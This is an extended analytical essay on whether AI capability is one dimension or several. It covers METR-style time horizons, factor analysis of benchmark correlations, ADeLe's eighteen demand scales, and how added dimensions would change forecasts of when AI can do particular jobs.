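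AI judgement is also weaker in some areas than in others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI's research judgement in political economy against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This may be because study design has well-known standards, while the value of a question may take years to become clear. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI now has better taste in experiments than human experts.

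### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. The rates varied widely by kind of task, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models.

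Those two figures don't hold human time fixed, so part of the gap between them may come from task length. OpenAI's figures by length help estimate how much. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The log-odds of success therefore fell by 0.46 when human time doubled, fairly close to METR's 0.6.

The gap between 79% and 25% is 2.4 in log-odds. For length alone to explain it, the serving tasks would have to be about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks at METR's slope, or almost 40 times as long at OpenAI's. If a typical monitoring task takes half an hour, a serving task would take 8 to 20 hours. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the kind of work matters as well. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may give them only the easier monitoring work.

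The high score for monitoring is some evidence against the view that changing conditions make AI agents fail. A training run keeps changing, so monitoring it should have high dynamic complexity. But the agent may only have to notice a problem and report it, whereas the ward manager has to revise her whole plan.

Real work can be much harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same nominal length, as OpenAI's figures also show. The two October rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, although press reports say recent models can complete tasks of about a working week on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He finds that horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than the horizon on Google's. He attributes the gap to the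 messiness of real work.

Some of the gap could instead come from whose time the hours measure. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI estimated how long tasks take its own experienced staff, and newcomers would be slower by a similar ratio, Naam's factor of 33 would fall to between 2 and 7. Some of the tasks that staff hand over may also be impossible, which would make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. So real work is probably harder than benchmark work of the same length, but by much less than a factor of 33.

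### Matching features to dimensions

Complexity theories also leave out perception. An agent that sees the screen poorly can fail at computer tasks that take people only minutes, such as closing the moving pop-up in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Wood's count of cues assumes that the performer can perceive them.

No study here holds human time fixed while varying one dimension of complexity, so the ratings below are judgements about indirect evidence.

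| Feature | Closest dimension | Evidence that it makes tasks harder for AI |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct steps | Component | Fairly strong: performance fell in four kinds of work, though other features changed too |
| More repetition and more material to keep track of | Mostly outside Wood's count of distinct acts | Strong for two small models on arithmetic, unknown for leading systems |
| Steps that depend on each other | Coordinative | Moderate: early errors persist, but accuracy also fell without dependencies |
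| Changing conditions | Dynamic | Weak: rarely tested, and agents did well at monitoring training runs |
| Unclear goals | Ambiguity, in Liu and Li's list | Moderate as part of messiness, weak by itself |
| Slow or uncertain feedback | Uncertain links, in Campbell's account | Moderate: poor results on judgement tasks, with length not held fixed |
| Mistakes that the agent can't undo | None | Weak: METR measured it only as part of messiness |
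| Success that software can't check | None | Moderate: several sources agree, but it often goes together with slow feedback |
| Demands on perception | None | Moderate: failures on short computer tasks |

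## Is AI capability one thing or several?

A task can be hard for AI because many steps depend on each other, because nobody can check the result quickly, or because the agent sees the screen poorly. One number could still describe AI systems well if systems that handle one of these problems better also handle the others better. This is the second condition on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist. Researchers usually test it with factor analysis, which grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's observation in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

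### From scores to factors

Suppose five AI systems take four benchmarks, two in maths and two in writing:

| System | Algebra | Geometry | Essays | Summaries | Average | Maths minus writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 41 | 23 | 21 | 30 | +16 |
| B | 42 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 40 | −8 |
| C | 42 | 42 | 64 | 52 | 50 | −16 |
| D | 50 | 62 | 60 | 68 | 60 | −8 |
| E | 81 | 75 | 63 | 61 | 70 | +16 |

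The two maths scores correlate at 0.86 and the two writing scores at 0.89. The correlation between a maths score and a writing score is lower, at 0.60, but still clearly positive.

Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between systems. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Here the first component gives all four benchmarks the same weight, so it amounts to the average, and it explains 77% of the variance. The second component, the difference between maths and writing, explains 17%. Quirks of the individual benchmarks make up the other 6%. The averages therefore capture most of the variation between these systems, but they don't show that C writes better essays than D.

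Factor analysis makes the stronger assumption that one or more hidden abilities produce the scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of those abilities plus a part specific to that benchmark. If a strict answer format makes some systems lose marks on the essays, factor analysis can assign the loss to the specific part. Principal components analysis has no such part, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains, so the loss distorts the components. The percentages from the two methods also mean different things, because factor analysts often report a share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which leaves out the specific parts.

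The number of factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for keeping them. Parallel analysis, a strict and popular rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the one random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. Zhu kept one factor under this rule, but notes that Maimon and colleagues used looser rules and kept eight, from 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

### The case for one factor

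Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate with one another even more strongly than the human test scores Spearman studied. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so they put AI systems in much the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. The benchmarks therefore have plenty of convergent validity but little discriminant validity, since a maths score predicts a programming score almost as well as it predicts another maths score.

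The early studies seemed to disagree about what this meant. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and concluded that their capabilities "are not monolithic". It found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a single dominant factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests. That factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in human test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first principal component explained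 nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%.

These results are more similar than they look. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that aligns each factor with a group of tasks and spreads the variance more evenly across the factors. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so a single unrotated component would have explained at least about 58% of the variance.

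Newer data have mostly supported a strong first factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a first component that explains about half the variance and has positive weights on all the main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Zhu's first component explains 79%, but both studies use scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they aren't independent confirmations. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 131 of which correlate positively with the first component. Two components predicted missing scores best, and the second separated benchmarks by subject.

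Epoch AI also found a second component. It had high weights on agent tasks such as office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis, but it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on, which would not be expected of a chance pattern.

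### Two abilities that grow together

Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are correlated because both grow with age. A factor analysis of the two would find one strong factor, even though reaching a shelf and defining a word place different kinds of demands on a child.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, could play the part of age. Suppose that programming and operating a computer through its screen are unrelated abilities, but each improves by 20 points whenever compute grows tenfold. At each level of compute there are four systems, one for every combination of strong and weak. The first number in each pair is the programming score and the second is the screen score:

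| Compute | Strong at both | Better at programming | Better at screen use | Weak at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 40 | 40, 20 | 20, 40 | 20, 20 |
| 10 | 60, 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| 100 | 80, 80 | 80, 60 | 60, 80 | 60, 60 |

Within each row, the programming score doesn't help predict the screen-use score, and the correlation between them is exactly zero. In the bottom row, for example, the two systems that score 80 on programming score 80 and 60 on screen use, and so do the two that score 60 on programming. Across all twelve systems, however, the correlation is 0.73, as high as Epoch AI's median for real benchmarks, and the first principal component explains 86% of the variance.

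That component describes the twelve systems well, but it reflects how developers built them and is not evidence of what the tasks require. If a developer added more code to the training data, programming would improve but screen use would not. The component can't be used to predict this, because the two abilities have always risen together in the table. The dominant factor across occupations has a similar weakness, since it partly reflects how employers group tasks into jobs.

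Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are higher when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the first principal component of benchmark scores rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

Size and date probably don't account for the whole factor, though. *Quantifying construct validity* uses 4,395 open models and 19 language and reasoning tasks. Correcting for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, whereas correcting for compute in the invented example would lower it to zero. When the thesis fits a statistical model in which size influences the abilities, it finds two factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one with 72%. This isn't strong evidence that size had produced the single factor,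 because rescaling the scores to follow a logistic curve gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%, with no correction for size.

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu corrected for release date instead of size. Date alone accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Zhu acknowledges that the correction also removes real progress, because newer models are better.

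What remains after these corrections could be a general ability, or it could be anything else that helps on every test, such as cleaner training data or a more skilled team. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Differences between submitters explained about 9% of the variance in scores, twice as much as differences in model architecture.

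Changes in training that help one ability and harm another are more informative than corrections for size. If a single ability lay behind all the scores, such changes should be rare. Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning (training to follow requests) did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on next-word prediction (−0.50). Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions did much better on an instruction-following benchmark than their general ability would predict, and worse on a benchmark of "soft reasoning". The gain was much more stable across repeated analyses (a reliability of 0.99 out of 1) than the loss (0.47). Both studies compared models that also differ in other ways, so an experiment that trained the same model with and without instruction tuning would be much more convincing.

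### The axis depends on who takes the test

Lewis argues that a common axis depends on the test takers as much as on the tests. Human brains resemble each other, and so do language models, so each group can have its own general factor. If AI systems took IQ tests and people took AI benchmarks, he expects a common axis would still appear but be much weaker. AI abilities look uneven to us partly because we take our own abilities as the standard. To a bat, animals that see well but echolocate badly might look just as uneven.

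Scoring people and AI systems together can also weaken the axis. If the invented table also included twelve people with the same pattern of scores as the twelve systems, but each 20 points worse at programming and 20 points better at screen use, the correlation between the two tests would still be 0.73 within each group. Across all 24 it would be only 0.36, because the difference between the groups runs against the correlation within them. The first component's share would drop from 86% to 68%, and the minimum with two tests is 50%.

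A strong factor among AI systems shows that they tend to struggle with the same tasks, but not that people struggle with those tasks too. This difference matters for any scale that uses human results to predict AI performance, as the time horizon does.

Even among AI systems, the choice of sample can reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for competition mathematics and soft reasoning had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, which raises both scores in the full sample, and caution that the negative correlation is specific to the selected group.

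The choice of tests matters too. Two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks were correlated at 0.96, so its average counted nearly the same thing twice. The model with the best average ranked 441st in mathematics. When Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks at random, a different model came first 38% of the time.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) suggests that the factor is weakening as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer calls these results provisional. Benchmark saturation could also explain the drop. Several of these benchmarks were close to their ceiling by then, and when all the systems score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations.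 Zhu's data from July 2026 still have a dominant factor, so if specialization is weakening it, the effect is still small on the benchmarks people use.

### Does the cause matter?

If AI abilities keep rising together, one number will predict them well, whatever the cause. Similarly, someone who knows only a child's height can make a fair guess at the child's vocabulary without knowing why the two are related.

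The evidence for this reply is good. When Zhu left out each work benchmark in turn, the average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the omitted benchmark's scores, and using three factors raised that only to 81%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities but finds that it predicts benchmark scores well. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks from simple benchmarks and data on models weaker than GPT-3.5. However, that result supports a few dimensions rather than one, because their method can use several components and programming ability mattered most for agents.

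Height and vocabulary rise together in childhood, so a nurse can estimate one from the other, but only until her patients reach their late teens, when they stop growing and go on learning words. How long AI abilities keep rising together depends on what developers do. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

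Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds somewhat stronger evidence in developers' spending on training data for particular industries. That spending would make less sense if training on one kind of task improved all the others, though developers might still find that the benefits spread widely.

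If AI abilities stop improving together, the most likely cause is training aimed at tasks that software can check. Suppose an index averages nine benchmarks with automatic checks and one that tests judgement, such as choosing a good research question. All ten have been rising by 20 points per generation. In the next generation, developers rely on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so the nine rise by 20 again but judgement rises by only 5. The index rises by 18.5 points, close to the usual 20. Anyone who used it to forecast judgement would expect nearly four times the actual improvement. A factor analysis might not reveal the problem, because nine of the ten benchmarks would still correlate with each other. The poor results on judgement tasks in METR's November update are what we would expect if this had begun. But AI was already weak at such tasks, so the poor results don't prove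 that judgement is improving more slowly.

Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

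## What would a measure with several dimensions look like?

If programming and judgement stop improving together, a measure needs a separate number for each, and someone has to choose which abilities to score. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, says factor analysis is a poor way to choose them because it finds only abilities that differ between the systems in the sample. If every current model read English equally well, reading wouldn't show up as a factor, however many tasks required it. The team instead chooses abilities in advance, drawing on psychology and research into animals and AI, and then checks how well they predict success.

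### Eighteen rating scales

The team's method is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It gives every task a demand profile, a list of how much the task requires on each of 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, finding relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
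| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences, everyday life |
| Other (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the task has appeared in books, tests or online), volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person needs) |

Human time is therefore one of the 18 scales, though it is estimated rather than measured. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

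Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and three example tasks for each level. The levels are meant to be comparable between scales, unlike O*NET's. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can solve a level 2 task, one in a hundred a level 3 task, and one in a thousand a level 4 task. The levels therefore describe difficulty for people more than complexity in Wood's sense. Zhou and colleagues also chose to treat the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, but they did not show that this holds.

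OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each task on one scale at a time, using a description of the scale, reasoning step by step and giving a whole number from 0 to 5. Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced about 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people on each case, and then settled their disagreements. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before they talked, and agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86. People who hadn't worked on the project might agree less.

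### From success curve to ability

To find a system's ability on one demand scale, testers take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They plot the success rate at each level of the scale and fit a falling logistic curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the same method as a time horizon, with rated demand in place of the time humans take. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 questions.

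Unlike an ECI score, this number doesn't change when other models' results are added to the data. It also depends less on the mix of questions. If the testers added a huge number of level 5 questions, Llama's average score on this set would drop from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Ability scores above 5 are less reliable. The battery has few questions that hard, and the best models answer many of them correctly, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues constrain the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit.

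### A profile with three demands

Suppose testers rate the file reader and the ward rota on three of the scales and measure one AI system on the same three. All the numbers are invented:

| | Logical reasoning | Formal-science knowledge | Understanding other minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| File reader's demand | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rota's demand | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The system has more than enough ability for the file reader. It falls short on the rota only in understanding how nurses who are tired will react to a request.

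Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give a formula for turning such a comparison into a prediction in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper. The chance of success on each scale is 1 / (1 + exp(demand − ability)), and one way to combine the chances is to take their geometric mean. The file reader's three chances are 88%, 88% and 95%, which gives 90% overall. The rota's are 88%, 98% and 27%, which gives 62%.

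The profile also shows which improvement would help more. Two more levels of logical reasoning would raise the rota's figure only from 62% to 64%, while two more levels of understanding other minds would raise it to 86%. A single capability score can't distinguish these two improvements.

The percentages depend on the rule for combining the chances. Multiplying them, as if the system had to pass three separate tests, gives 74% for the file reader and 23% for the rota. The geometric mean lets good reasoning partly make up for weakness with people, which may or may not be realistic for a rota. On real questions, with all the scales included, the geometric mean's predicted success rates were off by about 21 percentage points on average, so it is better for spotting a weak point than for estimating a success rate.

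### How well do the profiles predict success?

To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each model's results, using only the 19 ratings as inputs. They compared it with a small language model they trained on the full text of the questions, and with a method based on the average meaning of the words. The supplement adds a much cheaper method, in which GPT-4o rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

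The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting a model's average score for every question.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
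| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The full profile does at least as well as every alternative, and its predicted success rates are far more accurate than the trained language model's. On new benchmarks, they are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model. But the profile's lead over a single difficulty rating shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks, the test here that most resembles forecasting. Six ratings are enough to keep most of that smaller lead, although Zhou and colleagues chose the six using results from all the benchmarks, which probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

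The ADeLe Team calls volume "a very predictive dimension" and compares it with METR's time horizon. Volume ranks eighth in usefulness among the 19 ratings in the supplement. This ranking is weak evidence about METR's tasks because ADeLe's tasks are text questions, not day-long projects. The study also includes no model released after early 2025, and the team says the scales need updating for later models and agents.

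The difficulty of agent tasks seems harder to predict. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks before any agent ran them. They didn't use ADeLe's ratings. Their best predictor combined features of the task description with measures of how uncertain several language models were about a written plan for the task. Its rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.40 on new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The length of the description alone had a correlation of about 0.1.

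### A portfolio of attributes

Another proposal, from 2026, starts with the forecaster, who needs some attribute of an untried task to stand in for its difficulty. A good stand-in meets four criteria:

- **Measurable:** people can measure or estimate it before AI can do the task.
- **Interpretable:** a forecaster can judge roughly where an untested task would fall.
- **Stable:** AI performance follows a steady trend on it over the years.
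- **Sufficient:** it explains nearly all of what makes tasks hard, so she needs to know nothing else about the task.

The time a task takes humans is easy to interpret and has been fairly stable, but it is getting harder to measure and probably isn't sufficient on its own. If it were, a model would have the same success rate on any set of two-hour tasks.

The proposal is therefore to record several attributes of every task, starting with four: what the labour would cost in the real world, how much calendar time a similar task takes, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person must supply when doing the task with an AI system. Analysts would check how well each attribute predicts difficulty, then look at the tasks with the worst predictions for hints about which attributes to add.

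The proposal's preferred headline number is the combined cost of human and AI labour, which would replace human time. The file reader and the ward rota both used to take four hours. Suppose an agent now writes most of the file reader for $5, and the engineer, who earns $80 an hour, spends 15 minutes checking it. The combined cost is $25. The ward manager earns $50 an hour and still spends three hours on the phone. With $2 for an AI draft of the rota, her task costs $152.

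Measuring a task by its cost has practical advantages. Few people now want to do a long software task without AI, and measuring cost lets them use it as they normally would. Cost can also cover projects with several workers, handovers and reviews, and it counts an expert's hour as worth more than a beginner's. The main difficulty is that the same task will cost less next year, because AI labour gets cheaper and people change how they divide work with it. The suggested remedy is to keep dated sets of tasks, one priced in mid-2026 and another in early 2027, much as statisticians update the basket of goods behind a price index.

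A bigger problem is that the file reader is cheap because AI is already good at it, so combined cost partly measures the success it is supposed to predict. This is the circularity Hackman warned about. For a task that AI can't help with yet, combined cost is just the cost of labour, and pay didn't predict success on freelance software jobs. Cost may well be easier to measure than human time, but there is no evidence yet that it is closer to being a sufficient measure.

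### A sketch based on complexity

Neither proposal counts the dependencies between the parts of a task. The following measure, which does, is this reference's own construction, and nobody has tested it. It keeps human time and adds Wood's three dimensions:

| Attribute | What to record | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Time taken in successful attempts, plus the failures | Testers who time newcomers, as METR does |
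| Component | Each distinct act and the cues it uses | Two people who do this kind of work, separately |
| Coordinative | Which earlier acts each act depends on | The same two people |
| Dynamic | How the other two counts change when something happens partway through | The same two people, using records of several real attempts |

The raters would need a shared rule for where one act ends and the next begins, because the file reader's component score can be 40 or 2 depending on the rule. One possible rule is that an act ends when it produces something that another act or person uses, and that acts with the same instructions count once. The raters should also rate the tasks before seeing any AI results. A language model could do most of the rating once its ratings agreed with people's on a sample, as in ADeLe. Exam researchers have already developed the CRAS scales, which rate how demanding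 a question is on complexity and four other dimensions.

Nobody would have to choose the weights, because they could come from AI results:

log-odds of success = ability − a × time − b × component − c × coordinative − d × dynamic

Each attribute enters as a number of doublings, after adding 1 to Wood's counts so that a count of zero scores zero. With the counts from the earlier example, the file reader scores 5.4, 0 and 0 on Wood's dimensions, and the rota scores 4.2, 4.0 and 4.3. Time makes no difference here because both tasks take four hours. If the weights b, c and d were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the rota would be harder by about 2.3 in log-odds. A system that completes the file reader 90% of the time would complete the rota 48% of the time.

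This formula describes each task by several attributes but each system by a single ability. Psychologists call it a linear logistic test model, and it can improve predictions of difficulty even if AI capability has only one dimension. If the attributes' weights differ between systems, for example because one handles changing conditions much better than another, each system must also be described by several abilities.

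To estimate the weights properly, testers need tasks in which the dimensions don't all rise together. They could write eight versions of the file reader, covering every combination of few or many distinct acts, independent or dependent routines, and a fixed or changing format. They would adjust the amount of repetition so that each version still took a person about four hours. With three successful attempts per version, one family of tasks would require about 96 hours of human work.

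### What the extra dimensions cost

Covering every combination of three dimensions takes at least eight versions, or 216 if each dimension has six levels. The ADeLe supplement calculates that covering every combination of its 19 dimensions would take 6¹⁹ questions, about 600 trillion. Looking at one dominant demand at a time avoids this but leaves some scales with little data. The curves for understanding other minds, which matters most for the rota, are based on only about 300 questions.

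Rating by hand is also slow. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating the whole battery would take roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. The method therefore relies on a language model. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater gave nearly the same results, but a smaller Llama model's ratings agreed less with people's ratings and predicted less well.

Weights that come from data on today's systems also may not suit next year's. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the performance of Llama models and the fifth most useful for OpenAI's models, but it wasn't among the top ten for a family of DeepSeek models.

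Profiles are also hard to read. Most people can roughly picture a four-hour task, but not a task rated 3, 1 and 4, let alone one with 18 ratings. Missing types of task are also harder to notice in a test suite when each type is a combination of eight attributes.

Some attributes can't be rated until somebody has done the work. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted agents' success on new coding tasks better than their average success rates did, with the help of 15 features rated by a language model. But the ratings drew on each task's tests and reference solution as well as its description, and an unsolved problem has no reference solution. The sketch above has the same weakness, since nobody can list the acts in a project whose method is still unknown. Human time can also be hard to obtain. *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that new benchmarks appear too quickly for people to be timed on each one,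 and estimates human time from AI results instead. That saves money, but these estimates are no longer independent evidence about which tasks are hard for AI.

### Does a new dimension earn its place?

Given these costs, a dimension should be added only if it improves on the predictions that human time already gives. Testers can fit one model with human time alone and another with the new dimension added, then compare their predictions on tasks that were not used to fit either model. They should hold out whole families of tasks or whole benchmarks, because almost any dimension looks useful when the test tasks are near-copies of those used for fitting. A column of random numbers and the length of the task description are good controls, and Krsteski and Meyer used both.

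The choice of score also affects how accurate predictions appear. Krsteski and Meyer pooled the results of 497 agents and gave every task the same difficulty, so the predictions couldn't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. The AUROC was still 0.715, because most successes came from the stronger agents. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised it to 0.806. Zhou and colleagues score one model at a time, so differences between agents can't raise their scores, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks still may. A stricter test is how often the predictions put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order.

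A dimension also has to work for systems released later. Suppose a set of four-hour tasks is half file readers and half rotas, and today's system succeeds at 90% of the file readers and 10% of the rotas. Human time alone predicts 50% for both. A model that also includes the number of dependencies predicts 80% and 20%, which cuts the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.10. Next year's system succeeds at 95% and 90%, so the weakness that the dimension described has almost disappeared. Testers re-estimate the system's overall ability but keep the old weight for dependencies. Human time alone now predicts 92.5% for both, while the richer model predicts 99% and 86% and does very slightly worse, with an error of 0.070 against 0.069.

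To run this test, testers would fix the ratings and weights before new systems come out, estimate each new system's ability from a small sample of tasks, and predict its results on the rest. ADeLe hasn't yet passed such a test. Each of its predictors learns from the results of the same model whose success it predicts, so the figures above cover new questions but not new models.

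## What would several dimensions change in forecasts?

Adding a second dimension can change a forecast a great deal, even before anyone has measured that dimension well. The usual single-scale forecast uses three numbers: the current time horizon, its doubling time, and the threshold horizon at which AI could do the work in question.

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose the best system has a horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, and a forecaster thinks AI could do a certain job once the horizon reaches 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The horizon has to double twice, which takes about seven months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

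The threshold is usually a guess, but at this rate a bad guess changes the forecast fairly little. If the job really requires a horizon of 1,600 hours, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, or a year. An error in the doubling time matters more when the threshold is far away, because it affects every doubling needed to get there.

### The slowest ability

Now suppose the job also requires a second ability, such as negotiating with nurses, and AI can't do the job until it has enough of both. Each ability has its own horizon, measured on tasks that depend mainly on that ability. The forecast date for the job is then the later of the two dates on which these horizons reach the level the job requires.

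METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software, and a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, so large gaps of both kinds do occur. The table shows what similar gaps would do here:

| Second ability | Current horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 2 | 7 months |
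| Lower start | 48 minutes | 3.6 months | 7.6 | 27 months |
| Slower rate | 40 hours | 20 months | 2 | 40 months |
| Both | 48 minutes | 20 months | 7.6 | 153 months |

Starting 50 times lower delays the job by 20 months. Starting that much lower and also improving slowly delays it by more than 12 years, because the extra doublings also happen at the slow rate. A forecaster who can find out only one thing about a weak ability should choose how fast it is improving.

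Uncertainty pushes the date back further. If a job needs three abilities that improve independently, and each has an even chance of reaching its threshold by the end of 2028, the chance that all three will is one in eight. If all three depend on one general ability, the chance could be close to one half. The high correlations between benchmarks favour the second figure, as long as developers keep improving those abilities together.

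### When people cover the weak ability

The table is about AI doing the whole job alone, but employers rarely need AI to do that before they start using it. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and a person does the rest, the person gets through 1 / (1 − f) times as much work, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The ward manager spends three of the four hours each rota takes on the phone. If AI takes over the other hour, the drafting, she can finish 1.3 rotas in the time that one used to take. If it also handles the routine calls and leaves her one hour of difficult conversations, she can finish four. The hospital might then need fewer managers, although AI still can't negotiate with a tired nurse. Better drafting wouldn't let her finish more rotas, because each one would still need that hour of conversations.

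AI could change a job many years before it can do the whole job. Doing the whole job has to wait for the slowest-improving ability the job requires. How soon AI changes the job depends on how much of the work the faster-improving abilities cover.

### Why hour-long tasks stayed undone

In 2025, when the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people were still writing their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour to write.

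One reason was that horizons depend on the kind of task. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. On OSWorld's short computer tasks, the best system scored 42.5% when the article came out, and Epoch AI expected more than 85% by the end of the year. The actual figure was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on the Verified version in June 2026. The weakness on these short tasks therefore lasted about a year, which is roughly what we would expect if performance started low but improved quickly.

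Reliability was another reason. A one-hour horizon at 50% success shrank to less than a minute at 99%, if the fitted curve still held at that success rate. If the 99% horizon is still about 100 times shorter, a system with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a 24-minute horizon at 99%, which is long enough for most emails.

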